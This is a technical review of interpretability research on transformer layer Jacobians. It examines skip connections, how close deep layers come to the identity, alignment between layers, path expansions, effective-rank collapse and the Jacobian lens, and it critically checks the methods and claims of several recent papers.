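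For each layer, they compared the 10% of coordinates whose links were most spread out (boundary units) with the 10% whose links were least spread out. They measured the length of each coordinate's column of J, which is how far the output moves when that coordinate changes by 1. In the untrained OLMo, the two groups didn't differ significantly in any layer. Boundary units had significantly longer columns in 14 of OLMo's 32 layers at step 471,000 and in 24 at the end of training. The same was true in 16 of Llama's 32 layers and 4 of Gemma's 42, but in 13 other Gemma layers boundary units had significantly shorter columns.

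The number of significant layers depends heavily on the community-detection method. The four methods tested found an effect in 12.5% to 75% of layers for the final OLMo checkpoint, and in 3% to 50% for Llama. In both cases, the method used for the main results gave the highest figure. Communities of coordinates would also change if the residual stream were rotated, which makes them less fundamental than communities of neurons would be.

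The identity also complicates the comparison with the untrained model. The length of a column of J is about 1 plus R's diagonal entry when R is small, but depends mostly on the length of R's column when R is large. Scaling R up can therefore change which coordinates stand out. Comparing the columns of R instead would avoid this problem. Fernando and Guitchounts found that J's self-alignment predicts whether boundary units have longer or shorter columns. However, self-alignment rises with the identity's share of J, so the relationship may partly reflect how large R is.

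A second result is even more likely to come from the skip connection. They measured how much of J's squared norm remains when each community is treated as a single unit, and compared this with random groups of the same sizes. More remained with the real communities in all 32 layers of the untrained OLMo, by a median of 19 standard deviations, the largest effect in any of their models. They attribute this partly to the architecture.

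The identity alone could produce this effect. The skip connection carries every coordinate's activity forward, so a block's input and output should have similar communities. If the two sets of m communities are identical, the identity maps each community to itself and contributes m to the captured squared norm. With independently drawn random groups at the input and output, it would contribute only about 1. The effect would be strongest where R is small, as it is in an untrained model. Repeating the test with R, or with the same random groups at the input and output, would show whether the identity is responsible.

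### Whether deep layers approach the identity

If R kept shrinking relative to the identity, deep layers would eventually do almost nothing. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* that this happens in Pre-Norm transformers. They say deep layers contribute "significantly less (but not nothing)" because the layers' derivatives approach the identity matrix.

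For behavioural evidence, they deleted one layer at a time from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models, without retraining, and tested each resulting model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. For many layers after the 18th, the deletion reduced accuracy only slightly. In BERT-Large, which normalises after the residual addition, the late layers mattered more than the early ones.

Deleting a layer sets its update f(x) to zero, so these tests concern f(x) and not its derivative R, which can be large even when the update is small. Sun and colleagues also measured the angle between the stream at different layers, on a scale where 1 means opposite directions. They treat values below 0.2 as a sign of high similarity, but 0.2 corresponds to 36 degrees, and an update at right angles to the stream would have to be 73% as long as the stream to turn it that far. Their result for LLaMA2-13B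 is stronger, because the angle approaches zero in the last third of the network.

The theoretical argument starts from the normalisation derivative. If σ is the standard deviation of the stream's entries, Sun and colleagues bound the amount by which a block can stretch a perturbation by

1 + A/σ + B/σ²

where A and B are constants. As the stream grows, the last two terms vanish and R vanishes with them. This is the same 1/|x| factor that appears in every Pre-Norm branch. But the argument also requires A and B to stay fixed while σ grows, and it assumes that activations and weights are independent and normally distributed, which fits an untrained network better than a trained one. Its conclusion also doesn't match most of the trained models that Aubry and colleagues measured, where R's largest singular values showed no consistent trend with depth.

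Sun and colleagues then multiply these bounds over all layers. If the variance of the stream grows exponentially, the product stays below a constant at any depth, and from this they infer that deep layers are close to the identity. A bounded product doesn't imply this, because a stack of reflections also has one: each reflection preserves all lengths, yet none is close to the identity.

The exponential case also conflicts with the paper's own formula, which multiplies the variance by roughly 1 + 1/σ at each layer. If σ grew exponentially, these factors would approach 1 so quickly that the variance would level off. When the formula is applied layer by layer, the variance grows roughly as the square of depth. The theory therefore doesn't explain the exponential growth seen in real models.

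As direct evidence, Sun and colleagues show heatmaps of average Jacobians from LLaMA2-7B, where the diagonal stands out increasingly with depth. Heatmaps are a poor test of closeness to the identity in 4,096 dimensions. If R has 60% of the identity's norm, spread evenly over all 16.8 million entries, a typical entry is about 0.01, which would be almost invisible next to a diagonal of ones.

In a follow-up with some of the same researchers, *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Pre-Norm models with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers on 10 billion tokens each and measured the size of R as the Frobenius norm of J − I at every layer. The norm fell with depth, which supports the claim that later blocks are closer to the identity, but a falling norm can level off well above zero.

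Muhtar and colleagues also replaced each layer with its best linear approximation and counted the layer as effective if the loss rose by more than 10%. All 12 layers of the shallowest model were effective, compared with 18 of 32 in the deepest. However, a layer can fail this test without being close to the identity, because a layer that doubles every vector is also linear. The 32-layer model made the best predictions of the four models, so its extra layers were not useless.

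The answer is more direct for Llama 3.1 8B because it is the only one of Fernando and Guitchounts's three models with plain Pre-Norm blocks. OLMo and Gemma normalise the branch outputs. At the late end of the range, R's norm is 0.518 times J's. If R's trace is close to zero, R's norm is about 0.61 times the identity's. The triangle inequality puts this ratio between 0.34 and 1.07 whatever the trace is. At the early end, R's norm is about 3.6 times the identity's, again assuming a trace close to zero.

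So Llama's blocks move towards the identity, as Sun and colleagues predict, but remain far from it. If Fernando and Guitchounts computed the ratio from averaged Jacobians, individual blocks are typically even further away. The condition numbers, which don't involve averaging, also support the conclusion that individual blocks are far from the identity. If J has a condition number of 100,000, R must have a singular value of at least 0.99998, so a typical late block still changes some perturbation by about as much as the perturbation's own size.

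## Whether different layers' residual operators line up

The measurements so far describe each layer's R separately. Two layers can have equally large and equally non-normal residual operators that act on completely different directions of the residual stream, so researchers have also compared directions between layers. In language models, the two main comparisons seem to conflict on whether layers share any directions.

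### Residual alignment in image networks

Li and Papyan trained ResNets with 16 residual blocks on five datasets of small images. For a single image, they computed each block's R and its singular value decomposition, R = USVᵀ. The columns of V are the input directions, the columns of U are the matching output directions, and the diagonal matrix S holds the singular values.

To compare two blocks, they took the 30 leading directions of block 2 and computed U₂ᵀR₁V₂. The entry in row a and column b measures how strongly block 1 turns a perturbation along block 2's b-th input direction into one along block 2's a-th output direction. If both blocks have the same leading directions in the same order, this matrix is diagonal. Almost every pair of blocks they plotted showed a clear diagonal line in the trained networks, but no pair of different blocks did before training.

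The diagonal also appeared with U₂ and V₂ swapped, so each block's output directions also match the other block's input directions. A later block therefore responds most strongly to what an earlier one has added.

In the later blocks, the largest singular value of block i was close to 1/i. Such a block multiplies the component along the shared direction by (i + 1)/i, so a component of length i becomes one of length i + 1. The image's vector therefore moves in equal steps along a straight line, as Li and Papyan also observed. This argument assumes that R times the vector gives the update, which is not true in Pre-Norm transformers.

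The alignment disappeared when Li and Papyan trained eight-block networks without skip connections. It became stronger when they trained networks with stochastic depth, which randomly skips blocks.

They also proved that alignment is optimal in a simplified problem with two classes, where training chooses each R directly and pays a penalty for its squared Frobenius norm. The reason is visible with two blocks:

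(I + R₂)(I + R₁) = I + R₁ + R₂ + R₂R₁

The term R₂R₁ is zero if block 1's output directions are perpendicular to block 2's input directions. Aligning these directions makes the term as large as possible without increasing the penalty on the weights. Consistent with this, a stronger penalty increased the alignment in the real networks.

Li and Papyan describe alignment as a feature of networks that generalise well, but their fully connected network also showed it while classifying only 58.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

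### How the coupling score works

In *Transformer Alignment in Large Language Models*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in 38 language models. They later revised the study as *Transformer Block Coupling & its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, where coupling means that blocks adopt a common basis and perform similar computations. They write J for R, the derivative without the skip connection.

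The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model on a full prompt and compute R in two layers, usually for the effect of the last token's vector on its own update.
2. Find the K leading input and output directions of layer 2.
3. Compute U₂ᵀR₁V₂, as in the image networks.
4. Compare the result with S₁, the diagonal matrix of layer 1's own K largest singular values.

The mismatch is

m = ‖U₂ᵀR₁V₂ − S₁‖ / ‖s₁‖ₚ

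where s₁ is the list of singular values in S₁. With p = 1, the denominator is their sum, and with p = 2 it is the square root of the sum of their squares. The coupling score is 1 − m, so two layers with the same K leading directions in the same order score 1.

The first version of the study measured only the size of the off-diagonal entries, which makes unrelated layers look well aligned. In thousands of dimensions, 30 directions from an unrelated layer capture almost nothing of R₁, so all the entries are close to zero, including the off-diagonal ones. Comparing with S₁ fixes this, because the diagonal entries must then be as large as layer 1's own singular values for the layers to count as aligned.

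The revised score has a different problem if p = 1. For unrelated layers, U₂ᵀR₁V₂ is close to zero, so the score is about 1 minus the ratio of the 2-norm of s₁ to its 1-norm. This is 0.95 for 410 equal singular values and 0.81 if they fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3, .... A model could therefore score higher just because its singular values are more even. With p = 2, unrelated layers score about zero.

The plots don't depend on p, but they show absolute values, so they don't show the sign. If R₂ = −R₁, one layer amplifies what the other suppresses, yet the plot still shows a perfect diagonal. The score falls to −1 with p = 2, so it does reveal the difference.

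### Coupling in language models

Aubry and colleagues found diagonal lines for pairs of different layers in the trained models. With random weights, a diagonal appeared only when they compared a layer with itself, which always produces one. They also compared matrices for different pairs of input and output tokens, and coupling again appeared only after training. When they fixed only the input token or only the output token, the coupling was clear for some pairs and weak for others.

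Coupling grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps across the published checkpoints of the Pythia models. Together with the random-weight controls, this is good evidence that training produces the pattern.

The pattern across depth varies between model families. In the Llama models, coupling starts low, rises in the middle layers, then falls before increasing slightly in the final layers. In the Gemma models, it starts high and declines steadily.

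Aubry and colleagues' best-known result is that models with stronger coupling do better on benchmarks. With K set to a tenth of the vector length, a straight line fitted to the coupling scores accounts for 80% of the variation in benchmark scores (R² = 0.80). In the first version of the paper, which used a flawed measure, R² was 0.72 after they excluded models tuned for code or for following instructions. The relationship also held for other values of K.

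Coupling correlates with performance, but this can't show that coupling improves a model, because longer training could increase both. Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B are similar in size, but Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and has a benchmark score of 39.3, while Llama was trained on 15 trillion and has a score of 62.35. Since coupling grows during training, we would expect it to be higher in Llama even if it had no effect on performance. The models are also not independent data points, because many belong to families that share data and training methods. Aubry and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't control for differences in training.

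Comparing the same model under different prompts avoids these problems. Aubry and colleagues did this by adding "Let's think step by step", an instruction intended to improve reasoning, to mathematics questions. Coupling rose in the Llama models, fell in Phi-2, and changed little overall in the Gemma models. If coupling tracked the quality of a model's reasoning on a particular prompt, we would expect a more consistent change.

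They also trained three vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches, on CIFAR-10. Each had 24 layers and vectors of length 192, and they differed in how often stochastic depth skipped a layer. Across the training checkpoints, coupling and accuracy had an R² of 0.93. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate strongly. A more informative test would compare fully trained models with different amounts of coupling. Varying stochastic depth could produce such models if it strengthens coupling as it did in ResNets, but it can also affect accuracy in other ways.

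### Forward alignment

Fernando and Guitchounts asked whether each layer writes into the directions to which the next layer responds most strongly. Their measure is

‖UᵀV′‖² / k

where U holds the k = 64 leading output directions of one layer and V′ holds the 64 leading input directions of the next. The scale is the same as for self-alignment, with a chance level of about k/d. The table gives averages over depth.

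| Model | Chance | With J | With R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.060 |

In trained OLMo, the overlap between layers peaks at 0.09 to 0.15 in layers 6 to 14 once the identity is removed. An overlap of 0.15 is equivalent to sharing about ten of the 64 directions, compared with one by chance. Llama has no such peak, and Gemma's overlap rises only modestly in its late layers. With J, Gemma's average overlap is 0.016, below its chance level of 0.025.

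Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the residual stream works mainly as a shared workspace, with little coordination between neighbouring layers. Their measurements support this only for the leading directions. A layer could still depend heavily on the previous one through the other 4,032 directions, and the skip connections could also carry information to a much later layer.

### Why the two results need not conflict

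Coupling compares two layers' inputs with each other and their outputs with each other. Forward alignment compares one layer's outputs with the other's inputs. Either measure can be perfect while the other is zero.

Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be perpendicular directions, and suppose that each R takes one direction to another, multiplies the length by 0.1, and sends everything else to zero. With only the leading direction counted, the measures are:

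| First layer, then second layer | Coupling | Forward alignment of R | Forward alignment of J |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ to e₁, then e₁ to e₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| e₂ to e₁, then e₂ to e₁ | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| e₁ to e₂, then e₂ to e₃ | 0 | 1 | 0.28 |

In the middle row, both layers are the same shear. They are perfectly coupled, but the second layer doesn't respond to the first layer's output. In the last row, the second layer responds only to the first layer's output, but the two layers share no input direction and no output direction.

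The last column shows that when R is small, J can have strong forward alignment even if R has none, and weak forward alignment even if R's is perfect. This is because adding the identity puts J's leading directions roughly halfway between R's input and output directions. The rise from 0.032 to 0.060 in OLMo is in the direction expected from the last row.

The studies also used different inputs. Aubry and colleagues kept the whole prompt, so each token attended to many others. Fernando and Guitchounts gave each block a single token, which changes the derivatives of both branches.

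Averaging could matter even more. Aubry and colleagues computed coupling separately for each prompt and then averaged the scores, whereas Fernando and Guitchounts averaged the Jacobians before finding the leading directions. Suppose that on each prompt, every layer responds only along the same single direction q, chosen at random for each prompt. Coupling is then perfect on every prompt, but the average R is close to a small multiple of the identity, which has no preferred directions.

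Real models are probably less extreme. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compared the leading output directions of Gemma-2-2B's layer Jacobians across inputs and found similarities of around 0.5 in intermediate layers. Averaging over inputs would preserve the part they share and blur the rest.

Neighbouring late layers in Llama do not have the same average R for single tokens, though they could still share some directions. If they had the same R, they would also have the same J, and J's forward alignment would equal its self-alignment. In the published results for these layers, J's self-alignment averages 0.56, while its forward alignment stays near 0.016 until it rises to 0.068 at the final layer.

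### Left and right directions

The two studies come closest to conflicting on whether a layer's input directions match its output directions. The first version of Aubry and colleagues' study lists the alignment of left and right singular vectors as a finding. The revised version defines a matrix with U₂ and V₂ exchanged, as Li and Papyan did, but gives no score for it. Aubry and colleagues then explain the nearly straight paths of token vectors by combining their linearised product formula with the assumption that R is approximately USUᵀ, with the same U in every layer.

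If R had this form, its leading input and output directions would be the same, and its self-alignment and forward alignment would both be close to 1. But in Llama 3.1 8B, R's self-alignment is low in every layer and its forward alignment is close to chance, so the assumption is wrong for the average single-token R in that model. It could still hold for individual prompts, but the diagonal lines in U₂ᵀR₁V₂ are not evidence that it does, because two identical shears produce the same diagonal.

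This also limits the comparison with image networks. Li and Papyan's theorem predicts that each block's output feeds the next block's leading input, which would give high forward alignment. Llama has almost none, so whatever causes coupling in language models may differ from the cause in ResNets. The theorem also covers a very different setting, with two classes and therefore one direction that matters, whereas a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens.

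### Whether a few large dimensions could produce the coupling

In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream have much larger values than the others, and they are often the same ones in many layers. If every layer also responded strongly to these coordinates and wrote strongly into them, the layers' leading singular directions would line up even if the layers had nothing else in common.

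The coupling score can be high even when most singular directions don't match, because it gives the most weight to the largest singular values. Suppose R₁ has one singular value of 100 and 29 equal to 1, and the other layer shares only the strongest pair of directions. With K = 30, the score is 0.95 for p = 2 and 0.96 for p = 1, although 29 of the 30 pairs don't match. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* found that a few directions dominate each layer's Jacobian in Gemma-2-2B, so this could happen in a real model.

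Aubry and colleagues varied K but did not remove the large coordinates. Every K includes the strongest directions, so varying it can't show whether a few large coordinates shared between layers produce the coupling. Their plots are better evidence against this explanation, because a diagonal line through many of the 30 directions requires more than a few shared coordinates. A direct test would set the rows and columns of R for the largest coordinates to zero and recompute the coupling.

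### A measurement that would settle the question

Both scores should come from the same models and prompts. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B would be good choices, because forward alignment is near chance in one and clearly above it in the other, and OLMo has an untrained checkpoint. For each prompt, researchers would compute R for the last token with the full prompt and again with that token alone. They would then calculate coupling, forward alignment and self-alignment using the same number of directions, both for each prompt and after averaging R over prompts.

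Reporting the overlap of input subspaces and of output subspaces separately would also help, because a low coupling score doesn't show which of them differs. Researchers could find the chance level by applying random rotations to the inputs and outputs of R₁, which keeps its singular values but destroys any relationship with other layers. Comparing scores with this chance level would correct for the effect of p.

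If coupling is high and forward alignment is low on the same full prompts, both studies are right: layers share input directions and share output directions, but the two sets are separate. If coupling disappears when the token is alone, it depends on context. If coupling is strong for individual prompts but disappears in the averaged R, the layers share directions that change with the text.

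## What happens when layers are multiplied together

By the chain rule, the derivative of a stack of blocks is the product of their full Jacobians. R describes what a single block has learned, but the product of the R matrices does not describe how the whole stack transforms a perturbation.

### A sum over paths

For three blocks, the product expands to

(I + R₃)(I + R₂)(I + R₁) = I + R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₂R₁ + R₃R₁ + R₃R₂ + R₃R₂R₁

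Each term is a path along which the perturbation either takes the skip connection or goes through the branch at each block. A model with 32 blocks has 2^32 paths, or about 4.3 billion: one that skips every branch, 32 that go through a single branch, 496 that go through two, and so on, up to one that goes through all 32. The product of the R matrices gives only that last path.

That path can be zero when other paths are not. Let every R be the shear [[0, 0.1], [0, 0]]. Its square is zero, so the product of all 32 is too. But the product of the 32 full Jacobians is I + 32R, which stretches some perturbations by a factor of 3.5 and shrinks others to 0.29 of their length. This stretching and shrinking comes entirely from the 32 paths that use exactly one branch. Researchers therefore have to put the identity back before they multiply layers. They can then subtract it once from the product, which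 leaves the sum of all paths through at least one branch.

The size of R determines which path lengths matter. If every R multiplies a perturbation by 0.1, paths through two or three branches contribute the most, and if it multiplies by 1, paths through 16 branches do. In a real model, the paths' contributions point in different directions and partly cancel. For independent random R matrices with trace zero, the fraction of the product's squared norm that passes through a given branch is on average the square of that layer's residual norm ratio. With Llama's ratios, this fraction would be between 0.27 and 0.93, so a typical path would use between 9 and 30 of the 32 branches. Trained matrices aren't random, so this estimate is rough, but it gives no reason to ignore the long paths.

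### Short paths in image networks

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) introduced the view of a ResNet as a collection of paths, and Elhage and colleagues later expanded one- and two-layer transformers into paths. Veit and colleagues also measured how much gradient paths of each length carry in a trained network with 54 residual blocks. They sent the gradient backwards through the branches of k randomly chosen blocks and through the skip connections of the rest. The gradient's size fell roughly exponentially with k. After multiplying the average size at each length by the number of paths of that length, they found that almost all the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 branches, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

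If each branch multiplies the gradient by s, the paths that contribute most go through about 54s/(1 + s) branches. Setting this to 11, the middle of the range, gives an s of about 0.26, so each branch passed on about a quarter of the gradient. Llama's average R changes the length of a random perturbation by a factor of about 3.6 at the early end of the layer range and 0.6 at the late end, so short paths don't necessarily dominate in Llama.

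Multiplying sizes by counts also ignores cancellation between paths. But Veit and colleagues tested their conclusion another way, by training a network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch, which kept the paths close to the lengths they had identified. The network's error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the ordinary network, but the difference was not statistically significant. So training this network does not require the long paths. *On residual network depth* (2025) recounts a related finding, that a much wider and shallower ResNet can outperform a very deep and thin one.

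### Paths for outputs instead of derivatives

The expansion is exact for derivatives, because each R is a fixed matrix once the input is fixed. But the paths aren't independent. R₂ is the derivative at an input that includes block 1's update, so even the path that skips block 1 depends on that update.

The expansion does not hold for the outputs themselves. Two blocks compute x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)), and the output of f₂ does not split into a part due to x and a part due to f₁(x) unless f₂ is linear.

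*Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) approximates such a split. A jet of order k is the Taylor polynomial built from a function's value and first k derivatives at a chosen point. To split f₂(x₀ + x₁), the paper takes one jet centred at x₀ and another at x₁, evaluates both at x₀ + x₁, and averages them with weights that add up to 1. Doing this at each of L blocks gives 2^L paths, plus a remainder that contains whatever the paths miss.

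An order-0 jet is the branch's output for one part of its input. An order-1 jet adds R, evaluated at that part and multiplied by the rest of the input. These paths contain the updates themselves, unlike a product of R matrices. An order-2 jet adds second derivatives, which describe how R changes when another block's update changes the branch's input.

In a residual network whose only nonlinear function is ReLU, order-1 jets with suitable weights reproduce the output exactly. For example, ReLU(3 − 1) is 2. The jet centred at 3 gives 3 − 1 = 2 and the jet centred at −1 gives 0, so putting all the weight on the first jet gives the exact output.

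This result doesn't hold with normalisation. The earlier two-dimensional branch f(x) = Wx/|x| produces an update of 0.8 at (3, 4). If we split the input into (3, 0) and (0, 4), the order-1 jets predict 1.33 and 1, and no weighted average of these is 0.8. The order-0 jets predict 0 and 1, which average to exactly 0.8 when the second has a weight of 0.8, so a higher order can be worse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder generally doesn't vanish as the order rises and that the expansion isn't unique, so they present it as a way to rewrite a network, not to approximate it.

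In GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models, the expanded predictions had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the real ones. But in some of these tests, Chen and colleagues optimised the weights separately for each text, which makes agreement easier.

Chen and colleagues also evaluated short paths on every token in the vocabulary, which gives a table of the word pairs those paths promote. Chat training reduced Llama 2 7B's score on ToxiGen, a toxicity benchmark, from 21.25 to 0, but the weight of toxic pairs in the table barely changed (from 0.0345 to 0.0338). They conclude that the training hid toxic associations without erasing them. The table alone can't establish this, because it leaves out the longer paths, which may have changed. Their better evidence is that the hardest prompts still produced toxic text 84% of the time, compared with 88% before chat training.

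### Effective rank across the whole stack

Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians from each layer to the end of the network and computed the effective rank of the product. In Llama 3.1 8B, it is about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers. For Gemma's full product, it is 5.9. OLMo's falls about eightfold during training, from about 326 to about 42, though Fernando and Guitchounts call this a drop of two orders of magnitude.

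The larger numbers are probably too low. To save computation, the researchers kept only the 512 largest singular values for Llama's matrices and OLMo's products, so the effective rank could not exceed 512. When they used all the singular values for the last layer of the untrained OLMo, they got an effective rank of about 4,006. The true drop in OLMo could therefore be much larger than eightfold.

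Multiplying matrices tends to lower the effective rank even if they have no learned structure. According to random-matrix theory, the product of 32 random matrices of Llama's size, without skip connections, has an effective rank of about 187. Llama's product has an effective rank of only 6.7, which is good evidence that training concentrates the product in a few directions.

A matrix can have a low effective rank because it amplifies a few directions enormously, even if it preserves all the others. For example, a matrix that multiplies seven directions by 1,000 and leaves the other 4,089 unchanged has an effective rank of 7.1, but it loses no information. The result therefore doesn't establish Fernando and Guitchounts's interpretation that only about seven of 4,096 input directions "survive end-to-end", limiting how many independent features the model can carry from its input to its output.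 Amplification is probably part of the explanation in the trained models, because the non-normal part of the Jacobians raises the norm of the full product by several orders of magnitude.

The single-token setting is only a limited problem here, because a token's effect on itself is exactly the product of its own derivatives. A language model's tokens receive information only from earlier tokens, so a perturbation can't leave a token and return to it through another one. But the distortions of the individual derivatives described earlier remain.

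### Removing the non-normal part

To find out what causes the collapse, Fernando and Guitchounts changed the Jacobians and multiplied them again. They started with the Schur form of each layer's average Jacobian, J = Q(Λ + N)Q*, where Λ holds the eigenvalues and N is the non-normal part. They then replaced J with

J(c) = Q(Λ + cN)Q*

for values of c from 0 to 2. Setting c = 0 removes N but keeps the eigenvalues, and c = 1 leaves the layer unchanged.

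The results were compared with two controls at c = 1. Control A replaced N with a random matrix of the same Frobenius norm. Control B kept Λ and N but gave every layer a random Q. The table shows the effective rank of the full product.

| Model | N removed | N unchanged | N doubled | Control A | Control B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 215.9 | 16.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 | 349.4 | 305.3 |
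| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 | not reported | not reported |

With N unchanged, OLMo's effective rank is 55.5 here but was about 42 in the earlier calculation. Fernando and Guitchounts don't explain the difference, but they built this product from the first layer forwards and the earlier one from the last layer backwards. If both calculations used the same Jacobians, the exact products would be equal, and the gap would come from keeping only 512 singular values at each step. The numerical error for OLMo would then be about a third, which is small compared with the effect of removing N.

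Removing N raised the effective rank about sixfold in the three trained models. In the untrained OLMo, changing c had almost no effect. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that removing N "largely dissolves" the bottleneck. This is too strong for Llama, because an effective rank of 45 out of 4,096 is still a severe collapse, well below the 187 expected for a product of random matrices. The eigenvalues and the Schur bases must account for much of that collapse.

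Control A shows that the norm of N does not explain the collapse, since a random matrix of the same norm gives a much higher effective rank. But it does not isolate the structure of N as well as Fernando and Guitchounts suggest. The random matrix also has entries below the diagonal, so it changes the eigenvalues, although they say the control preserves them. For example, suppose Λ is the two-by-two identity and N has a single nonzero entry, a 1 in the upper right corner. Both eigenvalues of Λ + N are 1. Replacing N with a matrix of about the same norm, with 0.7 in both off-diagonal corners and zeros elsewhere, changes them to 1.7 and 0.3. A better control would put random entries only above the diagonal and keep Q.

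Control B preserves all the eigenvalues and singular values of each layer but randomises how the layers are oriented relative to one another. In OLMo, this removes almost as much of the collapse as removing N does, but in Llama most of it remains. OLMo's low effective rank therefore depends mainly on how its layers are aligned, while Llama's depends more on the individual layers. This fits the forward alignment measurements for R, which were clearly above chance in OLMo but close to chance in Llama.

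### Why repeating the surgery on R tests nothing

Fernando and Guitchounts repeated the experiment on R = J − I, scaling the non-normal part of R and then adding the identity back. The results were almost the same, which they took as "ruling out the +I skip as a source of the funnel".

The two experiments are algebraically identical. J and R share N and can share Q, so adding the identity back gives the same matrix for every c:

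I + R(c) = I + Q(Λ − I + cN)Q* = J(c)

The second experiment therefore had to agree with the first, whatever the skip connection does.

The reported numbers do differ slightly. Removing N raised Llama's effective rank by a factor of 6.4 in the experiment on J and 7.7 in the experiment on R. For OLMo the factors were 5.7 and 5.6, and for Gemma 6.6 and 6.7. These differences can come only from numerical error and the choice of Schur basis, which depends on the order the software lists the eigenvalues in. For example, the matrix [[1, 1], [0, 2]] has eigenvalues 1 and 2. Removing N leaves [[1, 0], [0, 2]] if 1 comes first and [[1.5, 0.5], [0.5, 1.5]] if 2 comes first. For Llama, this arbitrary choice may change the result by about 20%.

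The conclusion itself can be wrong, as the stack of 32 identical shears shows. The full product has an effective rank of 1.04 out of a possible 2, and removing N from either J or R raises it to 2. By Fernando and Guitchounts's reasoning, the skip connections play no part in the collapse. But without them the product would be zero, and the stretching comes entirely from paths that take 31 skip connections and one branch.

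An independent test would scale the skip connection by several values of λ between 0 and 1, multiplying the layers' matrices λI + R together for each value. This shifts only the eigenvalues, which the surgery holds fixed, and leaves N and Q unchanged. If Llama's effective rank stayed near 7 at every λ, the collapse would not depend on the skip connection.

A second test would keep the identity and apply independent random rotations to the inputs and outputs of each R. This would preserve R's singular values but destroy the relationship between its input and output directions and its relationship to other layers. If the effective rank remained near 7, skip connections and branches of this strength would be enough to produce the collapse. Both tests need only the matrices Fernando and Guitchounts have already computed. Neither would show what a model trained without skip connections would learn.

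### The Jacobian lens

Researchers can also use the derivative of many layers to read what a model represents partway through its computation. An older method, the logit lens, takes a token's vector from a middle layer and treats the remaining layers as if they did nothing. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix W_U, which turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

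Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, account for those layers with the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced in July. They first multiply the vector h by an average derivative J̄:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J̄h))

J̄ is an average of derivatives over tokens and over 1,000 texts. Each derivative measures how the final vectors of a token and all later tokens change with that token's vector in the middle layer. When J̄ is the identity matrix I, the formula becomes the logit lens, which Chen and colleagues show is also an order-0 jet.

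The logit lens keeps only the identity path, while the Jacobian lens averages over every path. Unlike Fernando and Guitchounts, Gurnee and colleagues use full texts and average after multiplying the layers, so J̄ preserves relationships between the layers on each text. J̄ also includes effects on later tokens, for which no identity path exists.

J̄h shows which tokens h would, on average, make more likely if the model's response were linear. It does not predict the final vector, just as Rx does not give a block's update. Gurnee and colleagues say the lens is meant to find concepts the model could put into words, not to predict its next word.

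The tests mainly used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step. In one prompt, the model has to identify Mars to answer "red". The tests compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens, which fits a linear map at each layer to match the model's final prediction. The Jacobian lens recovered the intermediate concepts best in all six sets of prompts. Its advantage over the logit lens was modest in two sets and substantial in the other four.

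They also changed the vectors while the model ran. On the multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. Replacing one concept with another also switched the answer more often with the Jacobian lens, in three Claude models of different sizes. These interventions are stronger evidence than the readouts because they show that the model's answer depends on these directions.

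Several ways of computing J̄ gave similar results, including one that froze the attention weights and so kept only the value path through attention. Averaging over as few as 10 texts was enough to beat the other lenses.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens mostly produced noise, and the vectors it assigned to different tokens occupied only a small part of the residual stream. This resembles the low effective rank that Fernando and Guitchounts found for products starting in early layers, and the lens result comes from different models running on full texts. But averaging can cancel anything that varies between texts, so the derivative on a single text could still have a much higher effective rank. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may miss content present in these layers.

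An informal replication on GPT-2 reported that the Jacobian lens failed. The lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Increasing the number of texts from 30 to 150 did not change the outcome in the small model. Leaving out the first tokens of each text improved the typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but the logit lens still did much better.

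These results don't contradict the main claim. Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. The replication found it was worse at predicting the five tokens after that, too. This second result is harder to dismiss because the lens averages over effects on later tokens, but the test still measures how well the lens predicts the model's output, not the unstated intermediate steps toward an answer.

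*J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. This suggests the method can work outside Claude but doesn't show how reliably. A more informative replication would use an open model that can answer multi-step questions, check how often each lens finds the intermediate concept, and then swap that concept for another to see whether the answer changes.

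## Linear maps fitted between layers, with and without the skip

A Jacobian describes how a layer responds to small changes around one input. Researchers can also fit a matrix to a layer by linear regression. They run the model on many texts, record the vectors entering and leaving the layer, and find the matrix that best predicts the outputs from the inputs. The skip connection matters at least as much here as for derivatives, because a layer's output is easy to predict when it is almost the same as the input.

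### A fit over many inputs and a derivative at one

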